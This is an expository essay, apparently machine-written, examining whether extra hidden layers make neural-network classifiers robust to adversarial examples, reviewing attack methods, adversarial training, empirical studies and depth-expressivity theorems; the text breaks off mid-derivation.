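# Why extra hidden layers do not by themselves make neural networks robust to adversarial examples

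## The argument that depth should protect, and the terms it uses

An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately changed slightly so that a classifier gets it wrong, although the right answer has not changed. The input is usually a photograph. An attacker changes thousands of pixel values by amounts too small to see, so people still see the same car but the program reports something else. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) named these inputs in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, and the discovery contradicted their expectations. They wrote that if a deep network recognises objects well in new pictures, "We expect such network to be robust to small perturbations of its input", because a small perturbation does not normally change what a picture shows.

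Deep networks trained in the ordinary way are easy to fool with tiny changes to their input, despite an argument that depth should protect them. Each layer applies a further step of computation to the results of the one before, and with more steps a network can compute more complicated functions. It seems to follow that enough layers should let a network cope with tiny input changes, even if a shallow network cannot. Explaining where this argument fails requires some terms.

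### A classifier built from layers

A classifier takes an input and returns one label from a fixed list. The example here is CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small colour photographs. Each picture has 32 by 32 pixels and three colour values per pixel, so an input *x* is a list of 3,072 numbers. The ten labels include cat, ship and truck.

The smallest working part of a neural network is a unit, or neuron. It multiplies each incoming number by a weight, adds the products and another number called the bias, and applies a fixed non-linear function to the sum. A very common choice is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, max(0, *z*), which turns a negative sum *z* into zero and leaves a positive one unchanged. Without a non-linear function, extra layers would not let the network compute anything new, because a chain of weighted sums is equivalent to a single weighted sum.

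A layer is a group of units that all take the same inputs. In the notation of Petersen and Zech (2024), in *Mathematical theory of deep learning*, a ReLU layer computes

$$x^{(\ell)} = \max\left(0,\; W^{(\ell-1)}x^{(\ell-1)} + b^{(\ell-1)}\right),$$

where $x^{(0)}$ is the picture, each row of the matrix $W$ holds the weights of one unit, and the vector $b$ holds the biases. Layers of this kind, between the input and the output, are hidden layers. The output layer leaves out the ReLU and produces ten scores, one per label, and the highest score decides the answer.

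Depth is the number of hidden layers plus the output layer, so a network with *k* hidden layers has depth *k* + 1. *A Study of the Mathematics of Deep Learning* (2021) uses the same definition, while Petersen and Zech leave out the output layer and would give this network depth *k*. Under either definition, one more hidden layer raises the depth by one. The width of a layer is its number of units, and the width of a network is that of its widest hidden layer. A CIFAR-10 network with one hidden layer of 1,000 units has depth 2, width 1,000 and about 3.08 million weights and biases. A second hidden layer of the same size raises the depth to 3, leaves the width unchanged and adds about a million more weights and biases. Adding layers usually adds parameters, so an improvement credited to depth may come partly from the extra parameters.

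Training chooses the weights and biases, written together as *θ*. It needs labelled examples and a loss, a number *L*(*θ*, *x*, *y*) that is large when the network with parameters *θ* gives a poor answer to an input *x* whose right label is *y*. For classifiers the usual loss is cross-entropy, minus the logarithm of the probability that the network assigns to the right label. With *m* training examples the quantity to minimise is the average

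$$\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} L(\theta, x_i, y_i).$$

Gradient descent lowers the average loss over the training examples. Backpropagation calculates how fast the average changes as each weight increases. The algorithm then moves each weight slightly in the direction that lowers the average, and repeats the process. Ordinary training means minimizing only this average, which includes the loss at each training example but no term for the points around it.

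### Small changes and how to measure them

Petersen and Zech define an adversarial example by three conditions. The changed input *x′* lies within a set distance of the original *x*, both belong to the same true class, and the classifier labels *x* correctly but *x′* incorrectly. The second condition excludes changes that alter the true class, such as repainting a cat until it is a dog. The "true class" here means the label a human would give the picture. The data alone cannot determine it, because the source of the training pictures may never produce one with crafted noise on it.

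Distance needs a norm, a rule that gives the size of a perturbation *δ* = *x′* − *x* as a single number. Two norms dominate the subject. The max norm is the largest change to any one entry, and the Euclidean norm is ordinary length, the square root of the sum of the squared changes:

$$\|\delta\|_\infty = \max_i |\delta_i|, \qquad \|\delta\|_2 = \sqrt{\textstyle\sum_i \delta_i^2}.$$

The perturbation budget, *ε*, is the size of the largest perturbation an attacker may make, measured in a stated norm. For CIFAR-10, *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020), a public ranking of robust image classifiers, sets it at 8/255 in the max norm and 0.5 in the Euclidean norm. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) still uses the same two values. Image files commonly store each colour value as one of 256 levels, which are rescaled to run from 0 to 1 before they reach the network. A budget of 8/255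 in the max norm therefore lets the attacker change all 3,072 values in an image at once, each by up to eight levels in either direction.

Each budget allows some perturbations that the other excludes. Changing every colour value by the full 8/255 gives a perturbation with a Euclidean length of about 1.74, more than three times the Euclidean limit. A perturbation that reaches the Euclidean limit by changing a single colour value shifts that value by half its range, which exceeds the max-norm limit. A claim that a network is robust therefore means little unless it specifies the norm and the size of the budget.

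Croce and colleagues justify budgets of this kind, here eight levels, on the ground that the right label should stay the same. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, argued for a stricter limit, because there is no good reason for a classifier to react to changes smaller than the precision of the camera or the file format, which for such images is one level. *Is RobustBench/AutoAttack a suitable Benchmark for Adversarial Robustness?* (2021) calls the eight-level budget unrealistically strong because even simple detectors can pick out the altered pictures. That is a fair criticism of the benchmark as a model of real attacks. It has less force here, because a picture that a detector flags as altered may still plainly show a ship, and a classifier that labels it a frog is then still wrong.

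A robust classifier gives the right label to an input and to every point within the budget around it. Robust accuracy is the share of test inputs on which a classifier does this, while plain accuracy, often called clean accuracy, is the share it labels correctly when the inputs are unaltered. Robust accuracy is much harder to measure. Croce and colleagues note that computing it exactly is NP-hard even for single-layer networks, which means nobody knows a method that stays fast in general as the problem grows. In practice, researchers attack the network and count the inputs it still labels correctly. If a classifier labels 95 of 100 pictures correctly and an attack breaks 40 of those, its measured robust accuracy is 55%. A better attack might break ten more, so any error in the measured figure makes it too high. For this reason, *RobustBench* runs four attacks in sequence, each on the pictures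 that the earlier ones failed to break.

### The basic attack, the basic defence and the Lipschitz constant

Goodfellow and colleagues introduced the simplest of the standard attacks, the fast gradient sign method:

$$x' = x + \varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}\left(\nabla_x L(\theta, x, y)\right).$$

Here *x* is the original picture, *x′* is the altered one, and *y* is the correct label. The parameters *θ* stay fixed because the attacker works on a trained network. *L* is the loss used in training. The gradient $\nabla_x L$ gives, for each colour value in the picture, how fast the loss changes as that value increases. The sign function keeps only the direction of that change, +1 for up and −1 for down. The budget *ε* sets how far each colour value moves.

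The attack uses the gradient to change the picture and raise the loss, whereas training uses it to change the weights and lower the loss. The attack ignores the size of each gradient entry because the max norm lets every input value change by up to *ε* independently, and changing any value by less gains nothing. If the loss were a linear function of the input, no attack within the budget could do better, and the loss would rise by *ε* times the sum of the absolute gradient entries. Real losses are not linear, so this guarantee does not hold for them. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016) stresses that the method is designed for speed and does not look for the smallest perturbation that works. Projected gradient descent, a stronger variant, takes many smaller steps and pulls the picture back inside the budget after each one. Surviving only the one-step attack is therefore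 weak evidence that a network is robust.

Adversarial training builds the attack into the fitting of the network. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, wrote it as

$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\max_{\delta \in S} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)\right],$$

where *S* is the set of perturbations within the budget and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over inputs and their labels. The inner maximum is the attacker's problem, to find the perturbation that hurts the current network most. The outer minimum is the trainer's, to choose weights for which even that worst case costs little. A training run alternates between them: attack the current network on a batch of examples, take a gradient step on the altered examples, and repeat. If *S* holds only the zero perturbation, the formula becomes the ordinary goal of low average loss.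 The maximum is the whole difference between the two kinds of training, and it is what puts robustness into the objective.

The Lipschitz constant is a property of the finished function. For a function *f* it is the largest ratio of output change to input change over all pairs of inputs, that is, the smallest number *K* for which

$$\|f(x) - f(x')\| \le K\,\|x - x'\| \quad \text{for all } x, x'.$$

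Suppose a two-class network gives a single score whose sign decides the label. If the score for a picture is 3 and *K* is 10, a perturbation of Euclidean length 0.2 can change the score by at most 10 × 0.2 = 2, so the label cannot change. If *K* is 100, the limit is 20, which is too large to guarantee the label. This does not show that an attack exists, because the function may be steep only far from this picture. Szegedy and colleagues noted that large bounds do not prove that adversarial examples exist, although small bounds rule them out.

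### The four premises

With these terms the expectation becomes an argument in four steps.

1. Extra layers let a network represent more functions.
2. Some function is both accurate and robust on the task.
3. A network of practical size can represent such a function.
4. Training finds that function, or something close to it.

Therefore deeper networks should be robust.

Each premise has some support. Theorems support the first, and the second is hard to dismiss because people still name the altered photographs correctly. The universal approximation theorem lends some support to the third, since even one hidden layer can approximate any continuous function on a bounded region if it is wide enough, though the required width may be far from practical. Gradient descent supports the fourth by routinely finding accurate networks with millions of weights.

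But the conclusion is false for networks trained in the ordinary way, so at least one premise is false or too weak to support it. The first premise is an obvious candidate for being too weak. It helps only through the third, by making it more likely that a network of a given size can represent a robust function. Together, the second and third premises imply only that some choice of weights makes a network robust. The fourth premise is needed to extend that conclusion to the networks people actually train.

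The fourth is a problem because of the words "close to it". Ordinary training brings a network close to a good function only on average over the data. A network could agree with a robust classifier on all but a minute fraction of possible inputs and still have an error within the budget of nearly every photograph. Szegedy and colleagues suggested that adversarial points are so improbable that a test set almost never contains one, yet dense like the rational numbers among the reals. This can't be literally true of a ReLU network, because its scores change continuously, so each clearly classified picture has a small ball around it that contains no errors. But an attacker can still succeed if the largest such ball is smaller than the budget.

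Much of the confusion about depth comes from treating three claims as one: that a network *can* represent a robust function, that it *does* represent one, and that training *leads* it to represent one. Suppose the input is a single number and there are two training points, −1, labelled negative, and +1, labelled positive. A classifier that switches from negative to positive at 0 gets both right, and so does one that switches at 0.9. With an attack budget of 0.5, the first is robust at both points, but the second fails if +1 is moved to 0.8. Even the smallest network can represent either function. A trained network represents one particular function, and an attack can probe whether it is robust. Whether training reliably leads to a switch near 0 depends on the loss, the algorithm and the starting weights, so knowing which functions the network can represent is not enough to predict it. If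 a deeper network can represent everything that a shallower one can, the most robust function it can represent is at least as robust as the shallower network's best, but the function it learns may be less robust.

Goodfellow and colleagues thought it somewhat misguided to single out deep networks for blame over adversarial examples, since these networks, unlike shallow linear models, can at least represent functions that resist them. They added that the universal approximation theorem does not guarantee that a training algorithm will find such a function, and that standard supervised training does not require the function to be resistant.

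Bubeck, Price and Razenshteyn (2018), in *Adversarial examples from computational constraints*, similarly list four possible failures. Either no robust classifier exists, or finding one takes too much training data, or the data suffice but the computation is intractable, or nobody has found the right algorithm yet. The first possibility contradicts premise 2, and the other three are ways premise 4 could fail. More data helps with the second, and a better training method with the fourth. Premise 3 has no counterpart on the list because Bubeck and colleagues consider classifiers of any kind and size, whereas an argument about adding layers also needs a claim about how large the network must be.

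## What happens to robustness when layers are added under ordinary training

Researchers can test the argument from depth by training networks of different depths in the ordinary way, attacking each one, and comparing the results. They have done so since 2013, on data ranging from handwritten digits to network traffic. Extra layers did not turn a vulnerable network into a robust one in any of these comparisons. It is harder to establish whether extra layers change robustness a little, and in which direction.

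### No hidden layers against two

The oldest figures come from MNIST, a collection of 70,000 grey-scale images of handwritten digits, each 28 by 28 pixels. Szegedy and colleagues took a softmax classifier, which has no hidden layers and turns weighted sums of the pixels straight into probabilities for the ten digits. They compared it with networks that had two hidden layers of sigmoid units, which use an S-shaped function where later networks use the ReLU. For each classifier they searched for the smallest perturbation that would make it misclassify each training image. They recorded its size as the root mean square change per pixel,

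$$\sqrt{\frac{1}{784}\sum_{i=1}^{784}(x'_i-x_i)^2},$$

with pixel values running from 0 to 1. Multiplying this figure by 28 gives the Euclidean norm.

The softmax classifier had a test error of 7.4%, and the average distortion needed to produce an adversarial example was 0.062. With two hidden layers of 100 units, the error was 1.64% and the distortion 0.058. With 200 units per layer, they were 1.54% and 0.065. Adding two layers therefore cut the test error by more than three quarters but left the average distortion about the same.

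Weight decay, a penalty on large weights during training, had a much bigger effect on that distance. When Szegedy and colleagues raised its coefficient in the softmax classifier from 0.0001 to 0.01 and then to 1, the distortion grew to 0.1 and 0.14, while the test error rose to 9.4% and 20%. This weakens the comparison of depths, because the deeper networks had less weight decay than any of the softmax classifiers. With equal decay, they might have been somewhat more robust than the softmax classifiers.

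In the same experiments, random noise with a standard deviation of 0.3, about five times the size of the crafted perturbations, produced a 15.6% error in the first softmax classifier but only 5% and 4.3% in the two deeper networks. The extra layers did help against random noise, so someone who tested only with noise could have concluded that adding layers makes networks robust.

Goodfellow and colleagues later ran their one-step attack on MNIST, changing each pixel by at most a quarter of its range. The digits stayed readable because the images are almost pure black and white. A shallow softmax classifier got 99.9% of the altered images wrong, with an average confidence of 79.3%. A deeper maxout network, whose hidden units output the largest of several weighted sums, got 89.4% wrong, with an average confidence of 97.6%.

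Even that ten-point advantage is doubtful. The one-step attack is exact for logistic regression, the two-class relative of the softmax classifier, but not for a maxout network, so a better attack might have closed the gap. Goodfellow and colleagues also tested a shallow network of radial basis function units, which respond only to inputs close to a stored pattern. It had no hidden layers, yet its error under the same attack was 55.4%, and it had low confidence when it was wrong. Changing the kind of unit lowered the error much more than adding layers did, although these units generalise poorly and so don't solve the problem.

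### Large image classifiers

Classifying digits is easy, and two hidden layers are few by current standards. In *Intriguing Properties of Adversarial Examples*, Cubuk, Zoph and colleagues (2017) compared models ranging from linear classifiers to Inception and ResNet, two families of very deep image networks. Some of the models classified images from ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in a thousand categories. On MNIST, they also sampled thousands of small networks, including fully connected ones with one to four hidden layers and 30 to 2,000 units in each. They measured adversarial error, which is the accuracy on unaltered inputs minus the accuracy under attack. For small attack budgets ε, this error followed nearly the same power law in all the models, *Aε^B* with *B* between 0.9 and 1.3, under both the one-step attack and projected gradient descent.

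They explain the common exponent by the gap Δ between a network's highest score and its second highest. A small perturbation of size *ε* narrows the gap by roughly *sε*, where *s* is a typical slope for that network, and the label changes once the gap closes. If the values of Δ across the test pictures have a density of about *C* near zero, then

$$\text{adversarial error} \approx P(\Delta \le s\varepsilon) \approx C s\,\varepsilon,$$

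which is a power law with exponent 1. In every model they examined, some pictures had gaps arbitrarily close to zero. Since linear models follow the law too, they concluded that the prevalence of adversarial examples is "not due to the depth of the model".

That conclusion is correct but limited, because the shared exponent does not make the models equally robust. *C* and *s* differ between networks, so a deeper network could have a lower error at every budget while following the same law. The errors themselves are more informative. On ImageNet, even a budget of 0.2 levels on the 0 to 255 colour scale, a change too small for an ordinary image file to store, lowered every model's accuracy by 10 to 25 percentage points.

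*Is Robustness the Cost of Accuracy?* (Su, Zhang and colleagues, 2018) is the best source for comparing depths within one design. The researchers attacked 18 ImageNet classifiers from seven families, using the same 1,000 validation images but excluding those that each model already misclassified. For each model, they searched for the smallest distortion at which an attack succeeded. Across all the models, this distortion fell roughly in proportion to the logarithm of the classification error, so each halving of the error rate reduced it by about the same amount. Models from the same family were similarly robust, which suggested that a network's design matters more than its size.

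Within the ResNet, Inception and DenseNet families, however, Su and colleagues found that an iterative attack needed slightly larger max-norm distortions to fool deeper versions. This is evidence in favour of depth, but their strongest attacks still succeeded on almost 100% of pictures for almost all the models, including ResNets with 50, 101 and 152 layers.

### One to five hidden layers, on digits and network traffic

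Depth is the main variable in two recent studies. In *Exploring the Effect of DNN Depth on Adversarial Attacks*, elShehaby and Matrawy (2025) trained five fully connected networks on MNIST and five to tell intrusions from harmless connections in network traffic records, each a list of 78 features. They attacked all ten networks with the one-step method at max-norm budgets of up to 0.1. In the table, the MNIST columns give accuracy and the intrusion columns give recall, the share of intrusions caught.

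| Hidden layers | Units in each | MNIST, no attack | MNIST, ε = 0.04 | MNIST, ε = 0.1 | Intrusions, ε = 0.06 | Intrusions, ε = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 64 | 88.3% | 76.4% | 35.3% | 99.8% | 70.0% |
| 2 | 64, 128 | 88.9% | 76.5% | 42.5% | 97.8% | 53.3% |
| 3 | 64, 128, 128 | 87.4% | 74.9% | 47.9% | 95.6% | 28.5% |
| 4 | 64, 128, 512, 128 | 90.7% | 75.0% | 50.1% | 95.4% | 32.5% |
| 5 | 64, 128, 512, 128, 64 | 89.5% | 73.4% | 45.1% | 59.2% | 0% |

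elShehaby and Matrawy conclude that depth has no significant effect on robustness on MNIST, but their results are mixed. At the largest perturbation budget, 0.1, accuracy rose by about 15 points between one and four hidden layers and then fell. At a budget of 0.04, the deepest of the five networks did worst. Because they used a one-step attack, we can't tell whether the gain at the largest budget is real. Their networks also misclassified one digit in ten without any attack, which makes them a poor basis for general claims about images.

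On the intrusion data, by contrast, accuracy under attack at a budget of 0.1 fell from 93.9% with one hidden layer to 80.0% with five. Accuracy understates this decline because about 80% of the test records were harmless, so a network can score 80% without raising any alarms. The five-layer network's recall of zero confirms that it did this. Without an attack, all five networks caught at least 99.9% of intrusions.

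The follow-up, *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (elShehaby and Matrawy, 2026), addresses the weakness of the attack by adding two iterative attacks to the one-step method. It covers about 2,200 configurations on a corrected version of the traffic data, with one to five hidden layers, 12 to 123 input features, and three activation functions. The average attack success rate, the share of adversarial inputs that flipped a correct answer, was higher with five hidden layers than with one under all three attacks and with all three activation functions.

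The evidence that depth hurts robustness is therefore fairly good in this setting, but it is uncertain how far it applies to other data. elShehaby and Matrawy suggest that a short input list gives an attacker little room to fool a shallow network, and that each added layer makes the network more complex relative to its input. But digits and traffic records differ in many ways besides length, so comparing them can't confirm this explanation. The attacks alter the feature list directly, and the changed list may describe traffic that no longer works or no longer does any harm. Some of the successful attacks may therefore not meet the definition of an adversarial example, which requires that the right answer stay the same.

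### Starting weights can reverse the effect

Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *Robustness in deep learning*, offer a reason why results on depth disagree. Training starts from random weights, whose scale depends on the initialisation method. In a layer with *m* inputs, He initialisation draws weights with variance 2/*m*, and LeCun initialisation uses 1/*m*. A ReLU layer discards about half of the signal's energy. He initialisation's factor of 2 makes up for this loss, but LeCun initialisation lacks that factor, so the signal shrinks to about √½ ≈ 0.71 of its size at every layer.

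Their measure is perturbation stability, the average change in the output under a random perturbation, calculated from the gradient at the original input:

$$\mathcal{P}(f,\varepsilon) = \mathbb{E}\,\big\|\nabla_x f(x)^{\top}(x-\hat{x})\big\|_2,$$

where $\hat{x}$ is a random point in the Euclidean ball of radius *ε* around *x*. Despite the name, a larger value means a less stable network. For a network with *L* layers of width *m*, *d* inputs and *o* outputs, Zhu and colleagues prove that under He initialisation $\mathcal{P}/\varepsilon$ is at most a constant times

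$$\sqrt{\frac{L^3 m}{d}}\;e^{-m/L^3} + \sqrt{\frac{o}{d}}.$$

Under LeCun initialisation the same expression has an extra factor of $(\sqrt{2}/2)^{L-2}$, which is 1/16 for ten layers. The bound grows with depth under He initialisation and shrinks under LeCun. The measured values followed the same trends in experiments on MNIST with fully connected networks of 2 to 10 layers.

The proof assumes lazy training, in which the weights hardly move from their starting values. It also gives only an upper limit, which can grow even when the quantity it bounds does not. For example, an earlier proof by other researchers gave a limit that grew exponentially with depth for a third recipe, which behaves much like He initialisation. Zhu and colleagues' tighter limit for the same recipe stays almost flat as long as the width is much larger than *L*³.

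The greater problem for adversarial examples is that the measure averages over random directions, while an attacker picks the worst one. If a score is a linear function of MNIST's 784 pixels, a random perturbation typically moves it about 1/28 as far as the most effective perturbation of the same Euclidean length. The deeper networks in Szegedy and colleagues' noise test coped better with noise but no better with crafted changes, which shows that robustness to noise can improve without robustness to adversarial examples improving.

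The measure also leaves out the gap between scores. Zhu and colleagues' networks have no biases, so before training a LeCun network is equivalent to a He network with all its scores multiplied by one small positive number. The LeCun network's outputs change less under any perturbation, but both networks give the same label to every input, perturbed or not, so the LeCun network is no harder to fool. Training breaks this equivalence, but a small change in output is still weak evidence of robustness unless we know how far apart the scores were. The result does show that depth can have different effects even for one architecture and one dataset.

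### Weak attacks and masked gradients

Su and colleagues' results show how much a weak attack can overstate robustness. Their targeted one-step attack, which must produce one particular wrong label, succeeded less than 3% of the time at every setting they tried, so every network would have seemed nearly immune if they had used that attack alone. But the iterative version, with just ten smaller steps, succeeded on most pictures for all 18 models.

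This matters for claims about depth because some of the evidence that depth helps comes from one-step attacks. Mądry and colleagues found that higher-capacity networks resisted such attacks better even after ordinary training. The larger networks may be more robust, or a single step along the gradient may be worse at finding adversarial examples in them.

Masked gradients, which give an attack no usable direction, are a more misleading version of the same problem. If the output of the one-number classifier that switches at 0.9 is completely flat around the training point +1, the gradient there is zero. The fast gradient sign method then leaves the input unchanged, and the classifier appears to withstand the attack, although moving the input to 0.8 would fool it. Something similar can happen in real networks, because a ReLU unit passes back a slope of zero whenever its sum is negative, and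 the cross-entropy loss is nearly flat where a network is extremely confident.

elShehaby and Matrawy themselves attribute the low attack success rates of their ReLU networks to masked gradients. If they are right, part of the protection they credit to a shallow ReLU design is a failure of the attack. Their trend with depth is less exposed to this objection, since it also appeared with two activation functions whose slopes don't drop to exactly zero in this way.

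Stronger tests reduce the risk. *Geometry Is Not Robustness* (Durgule, 2026) runs a 20-step attack from three random starting points on each picture and counts the worst result. Random starts help when the gradient vanishes only at the original input. But more steps and starting points don't help if the attack's settings suit some networks better than others. Su and colleagues tried a version of one attack that had to beat the correct class's score by a wide fixed margin. It almost never succeeded against one small network, a MobileNet, because that network's scores covered a different range, which made the margin hard to reach. Yet by the distortion measure, the MobileNet was among the most vulnerable of the 18 networks.

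Testing a network with attacks can only overestimate its robustness, so reports that deep networks are vulnerable are more reliable than reports that one depth is more robust than another, whether the deeper or the shallower network scores higher.

### Depth seldom changes alone

The other confound is that deeper networks usually differ in more than depth. In elShehaby and Matrawy's first study, going from one hidden layer to five also increases the intrusion detector's parameters from about 5,100 to about 153,000 and its widest layer from 64 units to 512. The fall in robustness could come from any of these changes. Su and colleagues' ResNets grow from 25.7 million parameters at 50 layers to 60.6 million at 152, and their accuracy rises from 75.6% to 77.8%, so the slight gain in max-norm robustness also has several possible causes.

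Differences in clean accuracy can make the same deep network look more robust on one measure and less robust on another. Robust accuracy can't exceed clean accuracy, so a network that makes fewer ordinary errors has a higher maximum score. Cubuk and colleagues suspected that this explains why larger networks often look more robust. Among 9,360 small networks that they trained partly on attacked pictures, accuracy under attack correlated strongly with clean accuracy and only weakly with parameter count. Su and colleagues measured how much distortion was needed to fool networks on pictures they had classified correctly, and found that more accurate models were easier to fool.

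The effect of depth can also be confused with the effects of other design choices, such as batch normalisation. This technique rescales the values inside a network using averages over a batch of examples, and is common in deep image classifiers. *Batch Normalization is a Cause of Adversarial Vulnerability* (2019) reports little or no relationship between depth and robustness in networks without batch normalisation.

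### How far the finding reaches

Experiments on image classifiers show, about as conclusively as experiments can, that extra layers are not enough for robustness. The deep ImageNet networks also had more parameters and higher accuracy, but these confounds don't weaken the conclusion. Strong attacks still fooled nearly all of these networks on nearly every picture. Deep networks that fail are enough to refute the idea that depth suffices, even without a careful comparison to matched shallow networks.

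The claim that depth makes no difference has much weaker support. Testing it would require networks with equal parameter counts and similar clean accuracy, strong attacks, and repeated runs from different starting weights. None of these studies of ordinary training meets all these conditions. The best evidence from images suggests that depth slightly improves robustness to perturbations measured in the max norm within some network families. The claim that depth reduces robustness has good support only in intrusion detection, where one pair of researchers tested the same five layouts on versions of one dataset.

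These limits apply to ordinary training. Under adversarial training, *Intriguing properties of adversarial training at scale* (2019) reports that deepening a ResNet from 152 to 338 layers increased robustness by 2.4 percentage points. *Exploring Architectural Ingredients of Adversarially Robust Deep Neural Networks* (2021), also using adversarial training, reports robustness differences of about 6 points between networks of roughly equal size that distribute their layers differently.

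## What extra layers let a network represent

Theorems about representation support the claim that extra layers let a network represent more functions. They also show that if a robust function exists, a network needs very few layers to represent it, provided those layers can be as wide as necessary.

### One hidden layer is enough

The universal approximation theorem concerns a continuous function *f* on a closed and bounded region *C*. For every tolerance *δ* > 0 there is a network *N* with one hidden layer such that

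$$|N(x) - f(x)| \le \delta \quad \text{for every } x \in C.$$

In *Interval Universal Approximation for Neural Networks*, Wang, Albarghouthi and colleagues (2020) explain intuitively that each unit can supply a step, and that enough small steps approximate any continuous function.

The approximation guarantee matters for robustness because it holds for every *x*. Suppose some continuous score *f* is at least 1 at every point within the perturbation budget of a positive example, and at most −1 at every point within the budget of a negative one. A network within 1/2 of *f* everywhere has the right sign at all those points, so it is robust at the same examples for the same budget.

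No such theorem holds for a network without hidden layers, and Goodfellow and colleagues based their defence of deep networks on this difference. A linear model that gives its training points different outputs cannot be constant near any of them. Its score *w*·*x* + *b* has the same slope *w* at every input, so if the score is flat around one training point, *w* must be zero and every input gets the score *b*.

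That slope can let small changes to many inputs add up to a large change in the score. If the weights for a CIFAR-10 image have an average size of 0.01, an attacker who stays within the usual max-norm limit of 8/255 can still move the score by about 0.96.

A classifier can be robust without having a flat score, though. With training points at −1 and +1, the linear score *x* gives the right label under every perturbation smaller than 1. Linear classifiers fail when no straight boundary separates the classes by a large enough margin. A network with one hidden layer can have a boundary that isn't straight, and its score can also be flat around the training points. For example, ReLU(4*x* + 1/2) − ReLU(4*x* − 1/2) is 0 below −1/8 and 1 above 1/8, so it is flat around both −1 and +1.

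### What further layers save

One hidden layer with enough units can approximate any continuous function, but further layers can let a network represent some functions with fewer units. *Representation Benefits of Deep Feedforward Networks* (Telgarsky, 2015) shows how large this reduction can be. The proof counts the straight pieces in the graph of a function of one number. Adding a function with *p* pieces to one with *q* pieces gives at most *p* + *q* pieces, but feeding one into the other can give *pq*. Wider layers add functions together and deeper networks compose them, so a ReLU network with *l* layers of *m* units has at most (2*m*)^*l* pieces, a bound that grows exponentially with depth but only polynomially with width.

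Telgarsky's test problem has 2^*k* evenly spaced points between 0 and 1, with labels that alternate from each point to the next. A network with two units in each of 2*k* layers can label them all correctly, but any network with *l* layers and at most $2^{(k-3)/l-1}$ units in each mislabels at least a sixth of them. For *k* = 43, the deep network uses 172 units, while a network with one hidden layer of 524,288 units still mislabels at least a sixth of the points.

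Telgarsky (2016), in *Benefits of depth in neural networks*, extended the result to any number of inputs and many kinds of unit. For every *k*, a ReLU network with 2*k*³ + 8 layers and 3*k*³ + 12 units computes a function that any network with *k* layers and 2^*k* ReLU units gets wrong by an average of at least 1/64 over the unit cube. For *k* = 20, the deep network has 24,012 units, and a 20-layer network needs more than a million to bring the average error below 1/64.

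These theorems establish premise 1, but the alternating points are a poor model of a task that requires robustness, because neighbouring points are 1/2^*k* apart and have opposite labels. No classifier of any depth can label them all correctly and also be robust to perturbations of half that distance. The deep network's advantage is that it can change its output very often over very short distances.

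Depth can also save units on functions that change less steeply. Eldan and Shamir (2015), in *The Power of Depth for Feedforward Neural Networks*, pointed out that Telgarsky's functions have exponentially large Lipschitz constants. They proved an exponential gap between the number of units that two-layer and three-layer networks need, using functions whose Lipschitz constant grows only polynomially with the number of inputs.

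It is less clear how often practical tasks benefit from depth. *Approximation Theory for Neural Networks* (2026) offers the intuition that vision and language have a hierarchical structure, which deep networks mirror layer by layer. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) notes that Telgarsky's theorem does not show that every practical task has such a structure, or that training will find the compact deep network.

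### Linear regions, possible and actual

With several inputs, linear regions take the place of straight pieces. As long as no ReLU unit switches between zero and positive, the output of the network is a linear function of its input. A linear region is a connected set of inputs, as large as possible, on which one such function holds. Montúfar, Pascanu and colleagues (2014), in *On the Number of Linear Regions of Deep Neural Networks*, proved that a network with $n_0$ inputs and *L* hidden layers of width *n* can have a number of regions of at least the order of

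$$\left(\frac{n}{n_0}\right)^{(L-1)n_0} n^{n_0}.$$

A ReLU network divides its input space into regions and computes a linear function on each one. The maximum number of regions grows exponentially with depth but only polynomially with width. A network with two inputs and three hidden layers of 32 units can have tens of millions of regions. Putting the same 96 units in one hidden layer gives at most 4,657, the largest number of pieces into which 96 straight lines can cut a plane.

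The exponential number of regions is a maximum over all possible weights, and typical networks have far fewer. Hanin and Rolnick (2019), in *Complexity of Linear Regions in Deep Networks*, proved that in a randomly initialised network the average number of regions along a line segment is proportional to the number of units, regardless of how they are arranged in layers. A unit creates a boundary wherever its weighted sum crosses zero. If the sum changes at a moderate rate and the bias is random, it crosses zero only a few times. Exponentially many crossings require very large or carefully coordinated weights. Telgarsky's construction uses coordinated weights, and Hanin and Rolnick found that adding random noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 to its weights and biases removed most of the regions.

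Training does little to change this. In a second paper, *Deep ReLU Networks Have Surprisingly Few Activation Patterns*, Hanin and Rolnick (2019) trained a network with three hidden layers of 32 units to memorise random labels for random points in the plane, a task on which extra regions should help. The network started with about 4,600 regions and never had more than a small multiple of that. A network of the same shape trained on MNIST had roughly 96 regions along a line, about one per unit. A theorem in *Expressivity Saturation* (Qi, Wei and colleagues, 2026) gives the upper limit along a line as the product of all the layers' widths after adding one to each, here 33³ = 35,937.

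Qi and colleagues counted regions exactly in small trained networks with few inputs. When they made the task harder by using random labels and more examples, the trained networks had markedly fewer regions. Hanin and Rolnick, by contrast, found that the number rose slightly as memorisation got harder, until the task became too hard and training failed. In both studies, the networks left most of the capacity that depth provides unused.

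The number of regions measures a network's complexity but is a poor guide to robustness, because the label can change in the middle of a region. A linear classifier, for example, has a single region and no region boundaries, yet small perturbations fool it. This casts doubt on a heuristic from Hanin and Rolnick, who proposed the distance from an input to the nearest region boundary as a lower bound on the distance to an adversarial example. They reasoned that two inputs in the same region are unlikely to get different labels. In their MNIST experiments, the average distance to the nearest boundary, multiplied by the number of units, stayed between about 0.4 and 1.5.

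### Two networks that differ only in their weights

Composition does not always produce complexity. *Depth-Width Trade-offs for ReLU Networks via Sharkovsky's Theorem* (2019) asks in general when repeated composition gives a function that is hard to represent and when it does not. A pair of simple maps on the interval from 0 to 1 shows why the difference matters for robustness. The first is Telgarsky's tent map, but the comparison with the second is an original calculation and not a published result:

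$$T(x) = 2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x) - 4\,\mathrm{ReLU}\left(x-\tfrac12\right),$$

$$S(x) = \mathrm{ReLU}\left(2x-\tfrac12\right) - \mathrm{ReLU}\left(2x-\tfrac32\right).$$

Applying either map *k* times takes *k* hidden layers of two units each.

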